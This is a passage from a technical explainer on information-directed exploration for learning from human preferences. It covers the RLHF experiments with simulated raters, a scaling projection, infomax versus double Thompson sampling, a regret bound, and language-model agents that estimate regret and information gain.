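| Online | Current model | Two random answers out of 16 | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | Current model | Highest-variance pair out of 16 | After every 64 choices |

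The measure of success is the win rate, the average probability that a rater prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed method matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000. This more than tenfold reduction in choices combines the effects of online training and exploration.

Online training lets raters judge the kind of answers the model currently writes, instead of those it wrote at the start. The paper's online method also has other advantages over the offline one. For each prompt, it trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers as well as on the pair the rater saw. It also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which is otherwise the predicted chance that an answer wins, minus 1/2. Without this constant, performance eventually collapsed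 unless the team lowered the learning rate or went back to an earlier version of the model, both of which gave worse results.

The gain from exploration is the difference in performance between the online and information-directed methods, which use nearly the same training procedure and the same number of candidate answers. The information-directed method also computes its main reward estimate with a small network instead of a single linear layer, but this change did not help the other methods. The paper plots all four methods but gives a number only for the combined gain. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, an article in the newsletter The Salt, the results show that online and periodic training help but still perform worse than the information-directed method. Exploration therefore seems to improve results, though the tenfold figure overstates its contribution.

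The periodic method cannot show any benefit at 20,000 choices. Until its first retraining at 25,600, it is the same as offline training.

### Simulated raters and the thousandfold projection

The team simulated the human raters in these experiments with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. This simulator is much larger than the language model it evaluates, and the team chose it so that the simulated preferences would be complex enough for the results to carry over to people.

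The same simulator supplied the choices during training and judged the final answers. The win rate therefore measures how well the language model learned the simulator's preferences, including any that differ from people's. The simulator also chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, which the agent's reward model assumes. Real raters may not follow that formula, so the agent could learn from them more slowly.

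The paper also projects that a million choices would do as much for the information-directed method as a billion would for offline training, a thousandfold gain. The projection comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate:

win rate = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of choices, and a and b are fitted constants. The offline runs used at most 200,000 choices, so extending their curve to a billion goes 5,000 times beyond the data.

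The projection is sensitive to b. The gain rises from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million only if b is about 2.18 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If b were twice as large, the gain at a million choices would be 500.

The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. But in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), every method they tested appeared to level off. They attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward models. They trained only the reward model, so a method that also trains the language model might keep improving for longer.

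### Information without regret

In information-directed exploration, the agent considers answers the current language model would give and chooses those that maximise a measure of information. It does not consider regret, so despite the method's name, it does not minimise the information ratio.

Ignoring regret is reasonable when a developer pays raters to compare answers, because only the final model matters. But people who compare answers while using a chatbot also have to rely on those answers, so regret matters and there would be more reason to use the full ratio.

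Counting information about the whole reward function also brings back the earlier problem of irrelevant information. Suppose four answers to a prompt have these possible rewards, where B's and D's rewards are independent and each value is equally likely:

| Answer | Possible rewards |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 3 or 1 |
| C | −2 |
| D | 0 or −4 |

Either A or B must be the best answer. But the predicted choice between C and D varies more, because D's reward is more uncertain:

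| Pair shown | Variance of predicted choice | Information about the best answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| C and D | 0.145 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the variance shows C and D, although neither can be the best answer.

Dwaracherla and colleagues saw what may be the same problem in their experiments. They compared four ways of choosing two answers from a language model, Gemini Nano, which they left unchanged:

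- Passive exploration takes two random answers.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with high estimated rewards but ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair with the highest variance, here out of 100 answers.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a reward function from an ensemble of ten and takes its best answer, then keeps drawing until another function prefers a different answer.

In the example with four answers, double Thompson sampling always shows A and B. If repeated draws give the same answer, the agent picks the second one at random.

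After training, the system answered each new prompt with the highest-scoring of 100 answers. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which had the best results overall. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept seeking information whether or not it helped find good answers. Passive exploration needed 30,000 choices to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

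One prompt shows how modelling uncertainty helped. The simulated rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. The Boltzmann agent's reward model wrongly came to favour the second. The double Thompson sampling agent also leaned towards the second at times, but its uncertainty still allowed for the first being better, and it eventually favoured the first. Such small differences are hard to learn from individual choices. On average, the simulator gave the same verdict twice on the same pair only about 62% of the time.

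The rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* is essentially infomax, yet it performed well, possibly because its language model learns too. As the model improves, it writes fewer answers like C and D, so the agent has fewer chances to choose them. In the 2024 experiments, the language model did not change and kept producing such answers, and the agent picked the most uncertain of 4,950 pairs for each prompt. But the 2026 paper did not test double Thompson sampling, so its results do not show which rule works better when the language model is also learning.

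### A regret bound for learning from preferences

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* uses the additive form of IDS, in which the agent picks a policy by weighing expected reward against information gain.

In each episode, the agent follows a fixed baseline policy once and the IDS policy once. A rater then compares the two trajectories (the sequences of states and actions). Only the IDS policy counts toward regret.

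The information term covers the states, actions and rewards along the trajectories, even though the agent never observes the rewards. A faster version of the algorithm leaves the baseline trajectory and the rater's choice out of this term. The bonus then favours unfamiliar behaviour, which may not produce an informative comparison. If one trajectory is clearly much better than the other, the agent can predict the choice and learns little from it, but the bonus may still be large. The DeepMind method instead uses only the uncertainty about the choice.

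For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret bound is of order

√(SAH⁴T),

apart from logarithms. The earlier surrogate bound for IDS with observed rewards was of order √(S²A²H⁴T). It may seem odd that an agent with less feedback has a lower bound. The paper mainly credits sharper analysis, but it also assumes that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true environment. This rules out, for example, raters who choose at random.

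The full bound also includes a number of episodes, T₀, that does not grow with T but could be large. With noisy raters, learning the rewards could take a long time without changing the stated growth rate. The bound is therefore little help in estimating how many human choices a language model would need in practice. The earlier doubt about surrogate environments also applies here.

The faster version is much easier to use because, like the earlier additive method, it adds the information term to the reward as a bonus. Developers could therefore train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm in RLHF. The paper has no experiments, so using the method for language models remains a proposal.

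### Asking a language model for regret and information

A language model can also be the agent that explores. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built an IDS agent from three kinds of prompt to a language model:

1. One prompt asks the model to keep a written description of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and to update it after each observation.
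2. Another asks for the expected regret of an action.
3. A third asks how many bits of information the action would give about optimal behaviour.

The model answers the regret and information prompts separately for every action. The prompts ask for cautious estimates, with the regret no lower than its true value and the information gain no higher. An ordinary program then searches all pairs of actions for the mixture with the smallest information ratio, which the DeepMind method does not use.

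Arumugam and Griffiths first tested the agent on Russo and Van Roy's problem with a revealing action, this time with ten ordinary actions. In ten trials, the IDS agent played the revealing action first and then always played the right one. An agent that used the same language model for posterior sampling never learned to do this.

The test did not require accurate estimates. The revealing action has an exact expected regret of 0.85 and an information gain of 3.32 bits, compared with 0.90 and 0.47 bits for an ordinary action. Because the revealing action is better on both measures, any estimates that rank the actions correctly on both lead the agent to choose it. The prompt also reminded the model that suboptimal actions can be informative.

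In the second test, the agent had eight attempts to guess a lock's code, which had three different digits and so 720 possibilities. After each digit, the agent learned whether the digit was in the right place, elsewhere in the code or not in the code. The IDS agent had lower regret than the posterior-sampling agent because it tested new digits faster.

Suppose the first attempt, 4-5-6, shows that 4 is in the right place and that 5 and 6 are not in the code. Seven untested digits remain for two places, so 42 codes are possible. A posterior-sampling agent tries one of these codes, so it enters 4 again and tests only two new digits. An IDS agent can replace the 4 and test three new digits, giving up only a 1 in 42 chance of opening the lock on that attempt.

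Exact estimates would prevent this. The agent's formula for regret assumes that someone who knows the code plays optimally after the current action. That person would also enter 4 first, so entering 4 has no regret and an exact IDS agent would always do it. Lu and colleagues found this weakness in their tests with chains of states.

The language model probably gave a different estimate. If it based the value of entering 4 on the agent's 1 in 42 chance of opening the lock, the regret would be 0.976 instead of 0. Replacing the 4 has a regret of 1 but gives the agent information, so it would then replace the 4. The prompt allows this kind of error because it asks for a value no higher than the true one. The good result on the lock is therefore weak evidence that language models can estimate these quantities accurately.

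The method also uses many calls to the model. With ten digits to choose from, the IDS agent needs 20 estimates for each digit it enters. Including three belief updates, it makes 63 calls per attempt, compared with five for the posterior-sampling agent. The number of calls grows with the number of actions, so the agent cannot score every possible sentence this way.

The written beliefs can fail too. Arumugam and Griffiths found such failures in their posterior-sampling agent, which keeps its beliefs in the same way as the IDS agent. In a small navigation problem with random outcomes, GPT-4o's description sometimes dropped a fact that the agent needed to find the best route. An agent using o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did about as well as ordinary posterior sampling when the problem had three states, but with four states its regret grew in proportion to time. In a customer-service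 task, GPT-4o's initial list of possible faults sometimes left out the real one. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed the same three-part design as a general template for language agents. They call the evidence for it preliminary and point to a single domain, the lock. They note that the IDS agent came closer to the Bayes-optimal policy there than the posterior-sampling agent did.

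In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), researchers train a language model to ask informative questions. They calculate the expected information gain from a separate probability model that they specify, so the language model can learn to ask good questions even if its own beliefs are inaccurate. On Twenty Questions, training improved the questions both for categories the model had practised on and for new ones.

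Rewarding expected information also worked better than rewarding the information each answer actually gave. Suppose 16 objects are equally likely. A question that splits them in half always gives 0.69 nats. Guessing one object gives 2.77 nats if the guess is right but only 0.06 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.23. If training rewards the actual information, a lucky guess earns four times as much reward as the better question.

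The researchers also rewarded the model for information gathered over several future questions, which helped in problems where the benefit of a question may appear only later. This addresses a limit of Arumugam and Griffiths's agent, which counts only the information in the next observation. However, the training rewards information alone, so the model does not learn to weigh it against regret.
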